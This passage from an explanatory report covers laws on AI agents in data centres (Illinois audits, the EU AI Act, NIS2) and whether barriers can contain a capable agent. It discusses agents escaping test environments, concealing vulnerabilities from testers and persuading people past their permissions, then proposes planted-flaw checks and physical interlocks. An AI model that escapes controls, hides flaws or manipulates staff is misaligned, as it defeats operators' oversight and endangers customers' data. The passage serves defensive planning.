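Illinois's law makes audits mandatory rather than voluntary. The data-centre company is likely to benefit mainly indirectly. If the law covers the supplier of the agent's model, the company can ask for the audit's findings and check whether the auditor tested access controls or only read the supplier's policies. Either way, the audit would not examine the locks and firewall rules in the company's own data hall.

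The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, resist attacks and allow a person to stop them, but lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Safety components of critical digital infrastructure count as high-risk, and one of the Act's examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud-computing centre. An agent that replaces drives and can't control the alarms probably falls outside this category. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must already test them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft, but those duties don't determine what a customer's agent may open or restart.

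NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, is more relevant to the hall. It requires the operators it covers to have access-control policies, and its detailed rules for data-centre providers include least privilege. These requirements still apply if an operator gives the account to an AI agent instead of a technician.

A company outside these laws can still make the voluntary practices binding on a supplier by writing them into the contract. The contract should name specific tests and results, because a promise to "follow NIST guidance" would be hard to enforce.

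### Whether barriers can be enough

An AI system that is better than its operators at finding flaws will probably find one they missed. It needs only one flaw that lets it escape, so the operators have to find every such flaw. If the services around the system contain 20 of them and the operators have a 90% chance of finding each, the chance that they find all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Recent evidence gives this argument some support. OpenAI's agents found a new way out a day after the company restarted its tests. UK AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a reliable technical barrier. The US agencies tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to National Law Review.

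The keepers could raise their chance of finding all 20 flaws to 82% by finding each one with 99% probability. Removing services could help almost as much. If only three flaws were left, the original 90% probability would give them a 73% chance of finding them all.

Testers can also use AI systems to search for flaws, as OpenAI does. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may conceal vulnerabilities instead of reporting them. The company could check for this by planting 20 known flaws in a copy of the hall and counting how many the testing agent reports. A high count would still be weak evidence that the agent finds and reports other kinds of flaws. The US agencies advise using AI systems as attackers only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems, which is another reason to use a copy.

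A sufficiently capable agent with enough time may still get out, so better odds don't refute the argument. The best reply is that access rules also limit what the agent can reach afterwards. No agent, however clever, can steal a credential from a machine that never held it. An agent that escapes with a token for one machine is less dangerous than one that escapes with an administrator's password for 200.

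This reply is strong but incomplete. The software that enforces most permissions can also have flaws, as OpenAI's package service did. An agent can also persuade a person to do what its permissions don't allow. The limits most likely to hold against a very capable agent are physical ones, such as a missing cable or an interlock, and keeping anything valuable out of its reach.

The disagreement therefore turns on how capable the agent is and how much harm would follow if every software barrier failed. Present agents don't get past everything. Some of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's controls held in July. Barriers are worth having against such agents. For a much more capable one, the company should assume that they will fail and work out what would happen next:

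| Equipment | What the agent could do if every software check failed | What would still limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Power switches | Send commands that have no effect | The selector on "local" |
| Robot | Damage machines in the aisle | The interlock, which cuts the motors' power when someone opens the gate |
| Cage locks | Open every cage | The mechanical lock on the room that holds the agent's server |
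| The 200 machines | Restart or wipe all of them | Nothing in the hall |

The last row shows the most serious problem, and another firewall would not fix it. The company needs a recent copy of its customers' data on storage that no machine in the hall can change, and it has to test that it can restore the data from that copy. If it can't keep such a copy, or if a full restoration would take longer than its customers could tolerate, it should not connect the agent to all 200 machines, no matter how many runs the agent has completed without a problem.
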